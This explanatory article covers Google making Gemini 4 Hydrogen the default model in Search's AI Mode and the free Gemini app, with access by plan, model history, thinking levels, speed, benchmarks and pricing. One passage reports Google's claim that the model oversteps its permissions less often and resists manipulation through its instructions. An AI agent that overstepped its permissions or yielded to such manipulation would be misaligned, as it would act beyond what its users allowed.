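# Gemini 4 Hydrogen as the default model in Google Search's AI Mode and in the free Gemini app

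## Google's AI search products and the change of 12 November 2026

Gemini 4 Hydrogen is a large language model that Google released on 12 November 2026. On the same day it became the default model in AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers in conversation, with links, instead of giving a ranked list of pages. AI Mode users now get replies from Hydrogen unless they choose another model. Google also brought the model to the Gemini app, its chatbot, which is separate from Search and has free and paid versions.

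Google announced all this in two blog posts published at the same minute. Robby Stein, its vice president of product for Search, wrote *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026), and Koray Kavukcuoglu wrote *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026). Kavukcuoglu wrote about the model itself and called it "our daily driver for agentic workflows", meaning tasks in which an AI system carries out several steps on its own. Stein wrote for people who use Search and promised them more helpful and more visual answers. Google describes the change as the biggest model upgrade to Search yet, according to Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026), which summarised Stein's post that day. That comparison includes the new default model Google gave AI Mode in May.

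Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search gets major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, reported that the new model was live in AI Mode worldwide from the first day. Southern (2026), in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode*, noted that Google also uses it for the hardest questions in AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary results. Southern added that the switch came two days into a core update, a broad change to the systems that rank web pages.

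### Language models and tokens

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next. Engineers train it on a very large body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well. The model works in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. A short, common word is usually one token, while a long or rare word splits into several. To answer a question, the model takes all the tokens so far, computes a probability for every token that could follow, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A 300-word answer takes about 400 rounds.

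Companies also measure a model's speed in tokens per second, set its price per million tokens, and use tokens to measure how much text it can take in at once. Hydrogen's limit is one million tokens, according to Gizchina's *Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen Launches with Faster AI and Smarter Search* (2026). That is roughly 750,000 words, or several long novels.

In Search, Google's systems look up web pages relevant to the question and pass what they find to the model, which writes an answer with links to some of those pages. Without this step, the model would have no information about last week's events and could not cite sources. The quality of the answer depends on both the search and the writing, so the same model can do better in one product than in another.

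On 12 November 2026, Google changed the model that writes answers in Search but left the search box looking the same. Owen (2026), in *What Gemini 4 Hydrogen means for your Google searches*, compares the model to a car's engine, which Google can replace without changing the dashboard. Within days, Google also removed the model's name from the AI Mode header, which had been the main visible sign of which model was in use. Schwartz (2026) reported the removal on 16 November in *Google Drops Gemini Label From AI Mode Header*, after Rajan Patel of Google confirmed it.

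### One question, four kinds of answer

*Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers* (Sood, 2026) uses the example of someone who wants a light laptop that runs all day on a charge and can handle video editing. This example shows the differences between Google's products quite well.

Google's ordinary search results give the shopper a ranked list of links to reviews, shops and perhaps a forum thread about fan noise. The shopper then has to open the pages and compare the products. Many people would run a separate search for each requirement, because a long query with three conditions has tended to return pages that match only one.

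For some searches, Google puts an AI Overview above that list. Google describes this short summary, written by a language model, as a "quick snapshot of key info" with links for further reading. The laptop shopper might see a few recommended machines with a line about each. Google's systems decide when to show an Overview, so users don't have to ask for one.

AI Mode replaces the ranked list with a single written response and supporting links. It has its own tab, next to Images, Videos and Shopping (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Mode*), and it breaks a request into many related searches before writing the response. For the laptop, that response could be a table comparing weight, battery life and editing performance. The shopper can then type "which of these is quietest?" without repeating the original request, because AI Mode keeps the context of the conversation.

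The Gemini app, which Google calls an AI assistant, would answer the laptop question too, but shopping research is a small part of what people use it for. Google's *Release Notes* (2026) for the app describe it analysing several documents at once, making images and video, building small working software prototypes and, for people who switch this on, drawing on their Gmail and Photos. A shopper choosing between two laptops could upload both specification sheets, ask for a comparison, and then have the app draft an email to the shop. Users can also pick a model from a menu in the app.

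The three parts of Search have become less distinct during 2026. In May, at its developer conference I/O, Google connected AI Overviews to AI Mode, so that a person who sees an Overview on the results page can ask a follow-up question that opens in AI Mode. Haynes (2026), in *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call*, argues that AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional Search are becoming one product. This is convenient for the person with the laptop question, but it makes it harder to know which model wrote which answer. Hydrogen handles only the hardest questions in AI Overviews, so the summary at the top of the page and the answer to the follow-up may come from different models, and AI Mode's header doesn't show the change.

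### How many people the change reaches

AI Mode had passed one billion monthly users by May 2026, according to Google's *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026). Google also reported there that AI Mode queries had more than doubled every quarter since launch. The number of users was probably higher by the time Hydrogen arrived in November, but it is hard to estimate the increase from the growth in queries, since queries also increase when the same people ask more.

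AI Overviews reach a larger audience than AI Mode. EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* reports that Google put the number of monthly users above 2.5 billion in June. That figure includes everyone Google showed an Overview, whether or not they wanted one, while the AI Mode figure is closer to a count of people who sought an AI answer or followed a link to one from an Overview.

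The Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users by 28 October, when Alphabet, Google's parent company, published its quarterly results, two weeks before the change to Hydrogen. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the app had 650 million a year earlier and 950 million in July, so it grew by 54% over the year but by about 5% in the last three months. Alphabet gave no figure for daily use, and a monthly count doesn't distinguish people who opened the app once from people who work in it all day. Outside data suggest heavier use, at least in the United States, where the research firm Comscore put Gemini's share of all prompts to seven AI assistants at 30% in June, up from 17% in January (cited in Rijo, 2026). Comscore did not disclose the size of its panels.

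These totals overlap, so adding them would count many people two or three times. But changing the default model in AI Mode alone affects roughly a billion people, few of whom will have read a blog post about the change.

Kanchwala reported in *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said when presenting the October results that queries in AI Mode are about three times as long as traditional searches. Pichai credited the AI features with the strongest year-on-year growth in search queries in five years. A fifteen-word query may contain several conditions and a misspelling, so a model has more to misread than in a query of three or four words. Google aimed most of its November promises at these longer, more complicated questions.

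### Where Hydrogen stands among the Gemini 4 models

Google offers the Gemini 4 models for different jobs. It released Argon on 13 October, only to consumers on its paid AI Pro and Ultra plans. It announced Carbon, which Pichai called Google's strongest frontier model, on 28 October and at first restricted it to a group of trusted cyber defenders. Carbon then reached AI Mode for Ultra subscribers, and by 16 November for Pro subscribers as well. Google intends Argon and Carbon for hard problems that need long reasoning. It built Hydrogen for everyday work such as writing, research and handling files, and Gizchina says the model puts speed ahead of deep reasoning. Owen, citing TechCrunch's report on the launch, attributes the split to the idea that people often do not need the strongest model and are better off with one that is quicker, cheaper and capable enough. The gap in ability may be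 smaller than these roles suggest. Лазовский reported in *Google выпустила Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, for the Russian site Lifehacker, that Hydrogen scored 51 points and Argon 50 on one broad benchmark.

### What Google promised

Google's first promise for Search is that it can now handle "questions with multiple parts, hard-to-understand typos, or highly specific requests", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Google Introduces Gemini 4 Hydrogen for More Nuanced and Complex Queries* (2026). According to Newsroom America, Google says this is because Hydrogen follows instructions more closely than before and is better at tool calling, which is a model's ability to use other software, such as a search or a calculator, while answering. Google says Search should therefore address each part of a question. The laptop shopper should get an answer that covers both weight and battery life, even with "battery"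 misspelt.

Stein also promised more links and a wider variety of them. AI Mode already used query fan-out, a technique that splits one question into several searches, runs them at the same time and merges the results. Stein wrote that Hydrogen's reasoning improves this technique, "connecting you to a broader range of helpful links than before", and that people would find sites they might otherwise have missed. By this account, a model that understands the question better can identify more of its subtopics and run searches for them.

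Google said that answers would also include more images and comparison tables, along with custom tools that Search builds for each question. In an example from Stein, reported by The Verge and cited by Owen, Search answered a technical question with an animated driving simulation that the user could operate. Google said that all of this would arrive "at the speed of Search", and that the better handling of language would extend to every language AI Mode supports.

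According to Лазовский, Google said that in the Gemini app Hydrogen keeps better track of long conversations and follows the style and format a user requests more exactly, for instance in an email or an edited text. It can also use material from Gmail, Google Drive, Airtable and Dropbox to carry out multi-step tasks. Because such tasks give the model some freedom to act, Google also claimed that it oversteps its permissions less often, stays within access limits more reliably and is harder to manipulate through its instructions. Hydrogen scored 96.7% on Google's internal test of honesty in AI agents.

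Google also said that Hydrogen, at its standard setting, completes tasks 2.5 times as fast as Gemini 3.8 Flash, the company's previous fast model, and that it makes less than a fifth as many fabricated statements.

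## Which users got Hydrogen, and which model it replaced

Google opened Hydrogen to everyone on 12 November, but access depended on the product and on whether the user paid. Users without a subscription get Hydrogen by default in AI Mode. In the Gemini app, they get it only when Google's system picks it for a prompt. iMagazine's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen trafia do wszystkich* (2026) reported that Hydrogen replaces the 3.8 Flash line, and Google compares the new model with 3.8 Flash. However, most people who now get Hydrogen were probably using a model older or smaller than 3.8 Flash.

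### Default, only model, menu choice or automatic selection

Hydrogen is the default model in AI Mode. A default model answers unless the user switches to another, which is often possible.

For about five weeks before Hydrogen arrived, free users of the Gemini app seem to have had only one model available, a small one called Flash-Lite.

A company can also list a model in a menu, so that it is used only when someone selects it. Subscribers have to select Carbon, Google's strongest model, this way. Or the company can have its software choose a model based on each prompt, an option Google labels "Auto" in the Gemini app. A headline calling a model "available to everyone" is true under any of these arrangements, even if the software rarely picks that model.

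The table shows Hydrogen's position in early December 2026. The details of what each subscription includes come from Google's plan page, and the information on AI Overviews comes from Southern. Prices are per month in US dollars.

| Product | Free | AI Plus ($4.99) | AI Pro ($19.99) | AI Ultra (from $99.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Mode | Default | Default | Default; Neon and Carbon in the menu | Default; Neon and Carbon in the menu |
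| AI Overviews | Automatic, hardest questions only | Automatic, hardest questions only | Automatic, hardest questions only | Automatic, hardest questions only |
| Gemini app | Automatic, some prompts only | Menu choice | Menu choice, alongside Neon | Menu choice, alongside Neon and Carbon |

Model access on the same plan differs between the two products. A Pro subscriber can use Carbon in AI Mode but not in the Gemini app, where Google reserves it for Ultra subscribers. A free user who wants an answer from Hydrogen is more likely to get one in Search than in the app.

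Hydrogen may also be the only model free users get in AI Mode. The plan page lists Neon and Carbon in Search only under Pro and Ultra. But Google's separate plan comparison lists "limited" access to "our advanced models" in Search for free accounts, without naming them. That phrase could refer to Hydrogen itself or to occasional answers from a stronger model.

### Neon and Carbon in AI Mode

Neon is the newest of the three models in AI Mode's menu. Google released it on 18 November for complex coding, analysis and business work, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*谷歌搜索引擎接入Gemini 4 Neon，AI Mode可手动切换模型*, 2026). Pro and Ultra subscribers could already use it in the Gemini app when Google brought it to Search about two weeks later. *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* (Schwartz, 2026) reported its arrival in AI Mode on 3 December.

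Hydrogen remained the default for subscribers, as it is for free users. According to *Google Brings Gemini 4 Neon to Search AI Mode* (Faisal, 2026), subscribers can choose a model by pressing the "+" button in the search bar, on a phone or a computer. Google labels Hydrogen for routine questions, Neon for closer analysis and Carbon for the hardest jobs. Stein described Neon as "fast help on your tougher, multi-step" questions.

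In AI Mode, Neon is rolling out worldwide, but Carbon is available only in certain countries, according to Google's plan page. Ultra subscribers elsewhere pay at least $99.99 a month, and the strongest model they can choose in Search is Neon.

Picking a model from the menu takes a subscriber straight into AI Mode, so the menu gives no control over AI Overviews. Google's system selects which questions in AI Overviews are hard enough for Hydrogen, and a paid subscription doesn't appear to change that.

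### Automatic selection in the free Gemini app

Reports differed on how people would get Hydrogen in the Gemini app. Poland's iMagazine said ordinary users would find it in the app's list of models. 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Hydrogen，免费用户也能用上新模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Google's announcement, said that for free users, whether the system calls Hydrogen depends on the prompt.

Google's plan page supports the Chinese report. It lists "Auto model selection" and no named model under the free plan, and the cheapest plan with "Access to Gemini 4 Hydrogen" is AI Plus. The report is also consistent with Google's removal of manual switching for free users a month before the launch, which Li (2026) reported on 9 October in *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*. iMagazine's description is right for subscribers, who have Hydrogen in their menu.

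The plan page doesn't explain how the system chooses a model or give the share of prompts that go to Hydrogen. Google presumably sends easy prompts to a cheaper model, since companies usually build such systems to save money. It might, for example, use the cheaper model to reword one sentence and Hydrogen to compare two uploaded laptop specifications. Free users can't choose between them. Reviews are also harder to interpret, because a journalist who tries the free app for a week and reports on "Gemini 4 Hydrogen" may have tested two models without knowing which one wrote each answer.

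Free users have some control over how long a model reasons. When Google removed the choice of model in October, it also began letting everyone choose a thinking level, which it calls "effort". According to Google's help page *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*, the levels are low, medium and high, and a higher level gives more thorough answers but uses more of the person's allowance.

Google measures that allowance by computing work, not the number of prompts. It introduced this system for adults on 17 May 2026 and extended it to under-18s on 24 July. How much a prompt uses depends on its complexity, the features involved and the length of the chat. Making images, video or music uses up the allowance faster, as does Deep Research, a tool that reads many web pages and writes a report. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the person reaches a weekly cap.

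The help page describes the free allowance only as "standard limits". Plus subscribers get twice that amount and Pro subscribers get four times. Ultra has two versions, with 5 or 20 times the Pro allowance, or 20 or 80 times the free one. Without a figure for the standard limit, readers can't convert these multiples into questions per day. Two free users could also send very different numbers of prompts, because one long chat with several uploaded files may use as much of the allowance as dozens of short questions.

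### AI Mode's earlier defaults

Google has changed the default model in AI Mode much less often than it has changed its list of models. In December 2025 it made Gemini 3 Flash the default worldwide. "Flash" was Google's name for its fast, fairly cheap models, and the company promised this one would handle complicated questions without slowing Search down.

Google next changed the default model in May 2026, at its developer conference. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Now Powered By Gemini 3.5 Flash With New Agentic Features* (2026) quotes Google describing Gemini 3.5 Flash as the "new default model in AI Mode for everyone globally".

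Google released new Flash models almost every month over the summer, but in AI Mode it gave them to subscribers first. It added 3.7 Flash in August. On 2 September it added 3.8 Flash for Pro and Ultra subscribers, who had to press the "+" button and select it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Using Gemini 3.8 Flash In AI Mode* (2026). The site noted that 3.7 Flash was still not free by then.

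There is no sign that 3.8 Flash later became the default for everyone. Google could have made that change quietly in the ten weeks before Hydrogen arrived, but it announced the new defaults of December, May and November prominently. In October it was also cutting free users' access to newer models in the Gemini app, so a free upgrade in Search would have been a little surprising. 3.5 Flash probably remained the default from May until 12 November, almost six months.

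If so, most AI Mode users went straight from 3.5 Flash to Hydrogen, skipping 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8. This may help explain why Google could call the change its biggest model upgrade to Search yet, because the default had fallen well behind the models Google was selling to subscribers. Only subscribers who had manually selected 3.8 Flash went from that model to Hydrogen. The rest had the same default as everyone else.

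Free users have also lost some choice in AI Mode since the previous winter. When Gemini 3 Flash became the default, Google let everyone in the United States pick the stronger Gemini 3 Pro from the menu, although subscribers had higher limits. A year later, only people who pay at least $19.99 a month can use Neon and Carbon, according to the plan page.

### What free app users had before Hydrogen

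Gemini 3 Flash became the Gemini app's default model in December 2025, according to Google's release notes. Google then added 3.5 Flash to the app's menu for all users in May and 3.6 Flash on 21 July. In August, free users could therefore choose a newer model in the app than the default in AI Mode.

That ended on 9 October. Mehta (2026) reported in *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans* that people without a subscription would lose Gemini 3.6 Flash and have only 3.5 Flash-Lite, the smaller, cheaper version of Flash. Google's help page confirms that accounts without a plan get Flash-Lite but neither of the two larger types, Flash and Pro.

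The exact version is less certain. Mehta's article gives 3.5 Flash-Lite in the text but 3.1 Flash-Lite in the summary at the top, and the help page has no version number. The text is more likely to be right, because Mehta describes there what Google's help page specified at the time. Either way, free users went from a full-sized Flash model to a smaller one.

The October change is hard to reconcile with the "Auto" label that free users got on the same day, because a system limited to one model has nothing to select. Google may have introduced Auto as another name for Flash-Lite to prepare the menu for Hydrogen, or Auto may have sent a few prompts to larger models despite the help page. The first explanation fits the help page better, since the page lists model access by plan and makes no exception for Auto.

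Free users of the app got Hydrogen about five weeks after a downgrade. In September they could select 3.6 Flash for any prompt, within the usage limits. In late October they had Flash-Lite. Since 12 November they have had Hydrogen, a newer and stronger model, for some prompts and probably a small model for the others. This is a clear improvement over October, but the gain over September is less certain because it depends on how often the system picks Hydrogen.

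AI Plus subscribers lost less because they kept Flash and Flash-Lite, but they could no longer use Pro, the larger reasoning model. Mehta gave 9 October as the date for them as well, while according to the help page they would each get an email with their own date. When Hydrogen came out, Plus subscribers could select it directly, so for $4.99 a month they can be sure which model they are using, which free users cannot.

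### Whether 3.8 Flash is gone

Hydrogen replaces 3.8 Flash in Google's model lineup. *제미나이 4 하이드로젠, 터미널벤치 18.2%에서 57%로…속도 2.5배 빨라졌다* (송, 2026) explains that Hydrogen takes over as the fast, economical model and that Google has dropped the Flash name for it. 3.8 Flash had held that position only since September. Kavukcuoglu's launch post presents Hydrogen as a fast, cost-efficient model for everyday tasks, which is how Google used to describe Flash.

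It is less clear whether anyone can still use 3.8 Flash. It seems to be gone from AI Mode, because Faisal's account of the menu in December lists only Hydrogen, Neon and Carbon. Google's plan page doesn't list it for the Gemini app either, but that is weak evidence that Google has withdrawn it, because parts of the page are evidently out of date. The page also omits Argon, which Google gave to subscribers in October, and still advertises 3.1 Pro, a model from February, as "our leading model".

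Unlike people who use Search or the app, developers who build software on Google's models usually name the model they want in their code, so a new release doesn't automatically change what their customers get. Five days after the launch, Digital Matters' *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Is Generally Available* (2026) offered developers a guide to moving from 3.8 Flash to Hydrogen, which suggests that some were still using the older model in mid-November. It is unclear whether they can still use it in December and when Google will shut it down.

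Google's launch claims about Hydrogen's speed and fabricated statements are relative to 3.8 Flash. In AI Mode, only Pro and Ultra subscribers who had selected 3.8 Flash were using it before Hydrogen. In the app, many people on Plus and above probably were too. Everyone else started from a weaker model, so their improvement in quality is likely to be larger than Google's figures. Their gain in speed could well be smaller, because Flash-Lite is a small model and small models tend to be quick. A free app user whose prompt now goes to Hydrogen may even wait longer for the answer.

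## How Hydrogen differs from Gemini 3.8 Flash

Google says Hydrogen finishes work sooner than 3.8 Flash and gets more of it right. Both claims depend on how much the model reasons before answering, which also affects the cost of each answer.

### What a thinking level changes

A language model does roughly the same amount of computing for every token it writes. If it has to answer immediately, a question that needs several steps gets hardly more computing before the first word than an easy one. Engineers address this by training the model to write out its working before it answers. Google calls this thinking, and researchers usually call the text a chain of thought.

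Suppose the laptop shopper asks whether a machine will last a ten-hour flight while editing video. A model that answers immediately might repeat the maker's promise of all-day battery life. A model with room to reason can first write down the battery's capacity, say 70 watt-hours, and divide it by a likely power draw of 20 watts to get three and a half hours. The model predicts each new token from the text so far, including these lines, so its answer can build on the result. It can also correct an earlier mistake before the shopper reads anything.

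The thinking level sets roughly how much of this working the model does. Hydrogen has four levels: low, medium, high (the default) and xhigh, or "extra high". No earlier Gemini model had xhigh. In *Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, a guide for the web agency DualMedia, Fernandez (2026) reports that Google recommends low for processing requests in bulk, medium when a delay would matter, and high or xhigh for complex reasoning.

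Answers take longer when the model writes more thinking tokens first, because it writes tokens one after another. They also cost developers more, since Google charges for thinking tokens as output, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026). At Hydrogen's price of $7.50 per million output tokens, a 300-word answer of about 400 tokens costs 0.3 cents. If the model writes 4,000 thinking tokens first, the same answer costs 3.3 cents. Thinking tokens are easy to overlook. In *llm-gemini 0.19.1*, Willison (2025) described fixing his own software, which had miscounted output for earlier Gemini models because Google reported thinking tokens and answer tokens separately.

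Google doesn't appear to have disclosed which reasoning level it uses in AI Mode. High is the default for developers who don't choose a level, but Google can set a different one in its own products. Its advice to developers points to medium for products where people are waiting for a response, and Stein promised that Search would stay fast. Medium or low therefore seems more likely for most queries, perhaps with more reasoning for difficult ones. If so, AI Mode users are getting a somewhat weaker Hydrogen than the one in Google's published results, which are for high and xhigh. *Gemini 4 Hydrogen vs Claude Opus 5.5* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports that low and medium noticeably weaken the model's reasoning across several code files.

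### Three meanings of "faster"

A model can be faster by starting its answer sooner, writing more tokens per second once it has started, or finishing the whole task in less time. It can improve on one of these and get worse on another.

Fernandez collected two sets of speed measurements for Hydrogen that look contradictory. The site Models.fyi reported 0.40 seconds to the first token and then 150 tokens per second. Another site, Temperature2, reported 62.31 seconds to the first token and 201 tokens per second at the xhigh thinking level, using data from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes rankings. Fernandez warns against treating the two as results of the same test, since the methods and thinking levels differ.

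The long wait is probably due to the model's reasoning. At 201 tokens per second, it could generate about 12,500 reasoning tokens in 62 seconds, while the 400-token answer that follows takes two seconds. The thinking level can therefore affect a user's wait much more than the output speed does.

When a model spends most of a task writing, the time it needs is roughly the number of tokens divided by the tokens per second. For example, another Gemini 4 model, Carbon, used about 123,000 output tokens per test task, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). At about 57 tokens per second, that takes 36 minutes. Gemini 4 Neon used about 15% more tokens but wrote 110 per second, so it finished in about 21 minutes, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

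A smaller model can also take longer than a larger one. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) timed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 13.5 minutes per task and the larger Claude Opus 4.8 at 6.4 minutes. Sonnet took longer because it used more output tokens.

### The claim of 2.5 times

Google's figure of 2.5 times refers to the time to finish a task (Riley, 2026, *Google releases Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a lower-cost model said to outscore Argon*).

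The speed Hydrogen needs to achieve this depends on how many tokens it generates. Suppose 3.8 Flash needs 10,000 tokens for a task and generates 100 per second, so it takes 100 seconds. Hydrogen then has to finish in 40 seconds. If it also needs 10,000 tokens, it must generate 250 per second, which is 2.5 times as fast as 3.8 Flash. If it needs 1.5 times as many tokens, or 15,000, it must generate 375 per second, which is 3.75 times as fast.

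Google's partners had the opposite experience, according to 송, finding Hydrogen 2 to 2.8 times faster while using 12% to 23% fewer tokens. In the same example, a model that needs 20% fewer tokens writes 8,000, and can finish in 40 seconds at double the old speed. So part of the gain may come from writing fewer tokens and the rest from writing them faster. But Google chose which partners' results to publish, and its launch announcement would be unlikely to include a company that found Hydrogen slow on its own tasks.

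Neither Riley nor 송 reports which tasks Google timed. That matters for Search, where part of the wait comes from running searches and fetching pages, which a faster model doesn't speed up. Suppose an answer takes ten seconds, four to find pages and six for the model to write. Making the model 2.5 times as fast cuts its share to 2.4 seconds, so the shopper gets the answer in 6.4 seconds, about 1.6 times as fast as before.

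### Terminal-Bench

The largest gain Google reported is on Terminal-Bench 4.1, where Hydrogen scored 57% and 3.8 Flash 18.2%. Google published both figures itself.

Terminal-Bench measures how well a model works at a command line, a text window in which programmers control a computer by typing instructions. The model gets a job, such as getting a broken program to run, and has to work out the commands, run them, read the output and try again when something fails. Each job takes many steps, and one early mistake can ruin the rest, so a modest improvement in reliability at each step can raise the final score a lot. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 92% of the time, it completes the job about 19% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes the job about 54% of the time. This calculation is simplified, since a model can often recover from a mistake, but it shows how a score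 can triple without the model becoming three times as capable.

The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In September, 3.8 Flash scored about 74% on DeepSWE, another test in which a model finds and repairs faults in a collection of code. *昨晚，硅谷经历了AI诸神之战* (Max, 2026) reported that this briefly put it first in the world. Since 3.8 Flash was already excellent on one demanding coding test, its jump from 18.2% to Hydrogen's 57% on the other probably shows that Google fixed a particular weakness. A comparison on DeepSWE would leave much less room for improvement.

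Google's figures also can't be ranked directly against other companies' results. Google's comparison with 3.8 Flash uses version 4.1 of Terminal-Bench, while Artificial Analysis runs version 4.0, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking* page.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is broader, combining nine tests into one score weighted equally across knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Artificial Analysis (2026) set out the current mix when it launched version 5 on 27 October.

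The knowledge-work tests include questions about PDF documents and long office projects with many source files. The coding tests are Terminal-Bench and FrontierCode 2.0, in which a model changes real software and graders judge whether the project's maintainer would accept the change. The science tests cover research tasks at a command line and hard physics problems. The general quarter is HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 very difficult exam questions, and AA-Omniscience, which tests factual knowledge and whether a model answers "I don't know" when it lacks a fact.

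In its announcement, Google reported 51 points for Hydrogen at the high level, just ahead of Argon, and 54 at xhigh. Artificial Analysis itself had scored Argon at 50 in October. In a later comparison of its Gemini 4 models, described by Willison, Google listed Hydrogen's quality as 54. That is the xhigh score, although the default level is high and the Gemini app's published levels stop at high.

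Argon's score fell from 53 at the end of September to 50 because the tests in the index changed. The 53 comes from version 4.3.2, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* shows, and that version had ten tests. Version 5 dropped three of them, added two and replaced three others with revised editions. The 53 is higher than Hydrogen's score at high, but the two scores come from different versions of the index and aren't directly comparable.

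Such changes have been frequent. On 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had already added two harder tests and removed one that had become too easy to separate the best models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 46 in June and 30 by the end of September, but because the tests had changed, the lower score doesn't show that the model got worse.

This also makes it hard to compare Hydrogen with 3.8 Flash. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) puts 3.8 Flash at 41. Hydrogen's 51 is ten points higher, but the two scores come from different versions. A better estimate compares both models with Argon. According to the same source, Argon was 12 points ahead of 3.8 Flash in September, on the old version. Hydrogen beats Argon by one point on the new version, so its gain over 3.8 Flash is perhaps 13 points.

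Even that is rough, because the new version didn't change every score by the same amount. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Argon tied at 53 in September, but on version 5 Astra's score rose to 57 and Argon's fell. 3.8 Flash's score could have moved in either direction. Hydrogen is very probably the stronger model by a good margin, but the exact gap is uncertain.

Thinking levels affect these scores greatly. On version 5, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, and GPT-6.1 Sol's scores span 20 points. If Hydrogen behaves similarly, its score at the low setting could be well below 51, and perhaps no better than 3.8 Flash's score at high.

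### Tokens and cost per task

The main criticism of Hydrogen is that it uses too many tokens. *IA : Gemini 4 Hydrogen pèche (lui aussi) par gourmandise* (2026), published by LeMagIT, a French site for IT professionals, blames the chain of thought, though it finds this more readable than before. The article considers Hydrogen a clear improvement on 3.8 Flash and close to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

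Cost per task is a useful check on this because it combines the number of tokens with their price. Aleinikov quotes Artificial Analysis' figures for Hydrogen, which are $1.87 per task at high and $3.16 at xhigh. The table compares these with other models' costs on version 5 of the index, using standard prices.

| Model and thinking level | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, high | 51 | $1.87 |
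| Gemini 4 Hydrogen, xhigh | 54 | $3.16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 50 | $7.68 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, max | 55 | $1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 58 | $10.04 |

Going from high to xhigh raises Hydrogen's score by three points and its cost by 69%. Google charges the same price per token at both levels, so the added cost comes from using more tokens. Hydrogen looks very cheap next to Argon, but OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scores one point more than Hydrogen at xhigh for 40% of the cost. The comparison with Sol supports LeMagIT's complaint, though part of the cost difference may come from what the two companies charge per token.

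Developers pay for the text a model reads as well as the text it writes, and on long tasks a model rereads much of its earlier work at every step. The number of output tokens therefore can't be calculated directly from the cost. Carbon's 123,000 output tokens cost about $2.46 at standard prices, less than a third of its $7.76 per task. If output makes up a similar share of Hydrogen's cost, Hydrogen writes roughly 80,000 tokens per task at high and 130,000 at xhigh, though the true figures could easily be a third higher or lower.

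The available figures for 3.8 Flash come from other tests. Max gives an average of $2.36 per DeepSWE task, which is a poor guide to the cost of the mixed tasks in the index. Digital Matters' *Gemini 3.8 Flash Costs 57% More to Run Than 3.7 Flash* (2026) compares the two older models on an earlier version of the index. Since their token prices were identical, 3.8 Flash must have used considerably more tokens. Earlier index results can't be compared fairly with Hydrogen's, because the newer tasks cost more to run. Argon's cost per task rose from $3.98 to $7.68 between September and October, at the same standard prices.

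The partners' reports that Hydrogen uses fewer tokens and LeMagIT's complaint that it uses too many may both be right. LeMagIT's *Gemini 3.8 Flash gagne en performance, mais coûtera 2 fois plus cher* (2026) noted when 3.8 Flash came out that it used a lot of tokens, so Hydrogen could use a fifth fewer and still use far more than its rivals. Google's models generally seem to produce long outputs. When Argon and GPT-6 Astra tied in September, Argon averaged 62,000 output tokens per task and Astra averaged 27,000.

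### What the prices show

Developers pay $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens for Hydrogen. 3.8 Flash costs half as much until 31 December 2026, after which Google will charge the same for both. Google's partners reported using 12% to 23% fewer tokens with Hydrogen. For a developer who sees the same saving, Hydrogen would cost about 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as 3.8 Flash in December and less than 3.8 Flash from January.

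People who use AI Mode don't pay these prices, and they aren't a reliable basis for estimating what a search costs Google. In Fernandez's example, a developer pays three cents for a request with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. An outside customer would pay $30 million for a billion such requests, but Google's own spending on chips, electricity and staff could be much lower.

The price list shows that price and cost are only loosely connected. According to TrustList, Hydrogen's price per million output tokens is $3.75 if the developer can wait, $7.50 normally and $13.50 for priority service. The price of 3.8 Flash will double on 1 January, although the model will stay the same. Willison called Gemini 4's pricing "really confusing", partly because Hydrogen was only 25% cheaper than the much stronger Carbon until a discount ended on 30 November.

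Google also hasn't disclosed how many tokens a typical AI Mode answer takes, and the number could vary a lot with the thinking level. Google may be able to reuse some of the work, since many people ask similar questions in Search. Developers get a 95% discount on input that the system has recently processed. But a search involves more than the model. After a free allowance, developers who want answers based on Google's search results pay $14 per 1,000 requests, or another 1.4 cents each. This price doesn't reveal what running a search costs Google either.

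### Coding scores and answers in Search

Most of the results Google emphasised at launch concern coding and long tasks, which have some relevance to Search. A model that can choose the right command, read the result and change its approach should also be better at calling a search tool and noticing when a page doesn't answer the question. Handling questions with several parts, as Google promises, requires much the same skill.

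But in a coding test, a model can run the program to see whether its repair worked, and the result is a clear pass or fail. The laptop shopper's question has no such check. The answer depends on which reviews Google's systems find, whether those reviews are honest and up to date, and how well the model weighs them against each other. An extra minute of reasoning won't help if all the retrieved pages describe last year's laptop.

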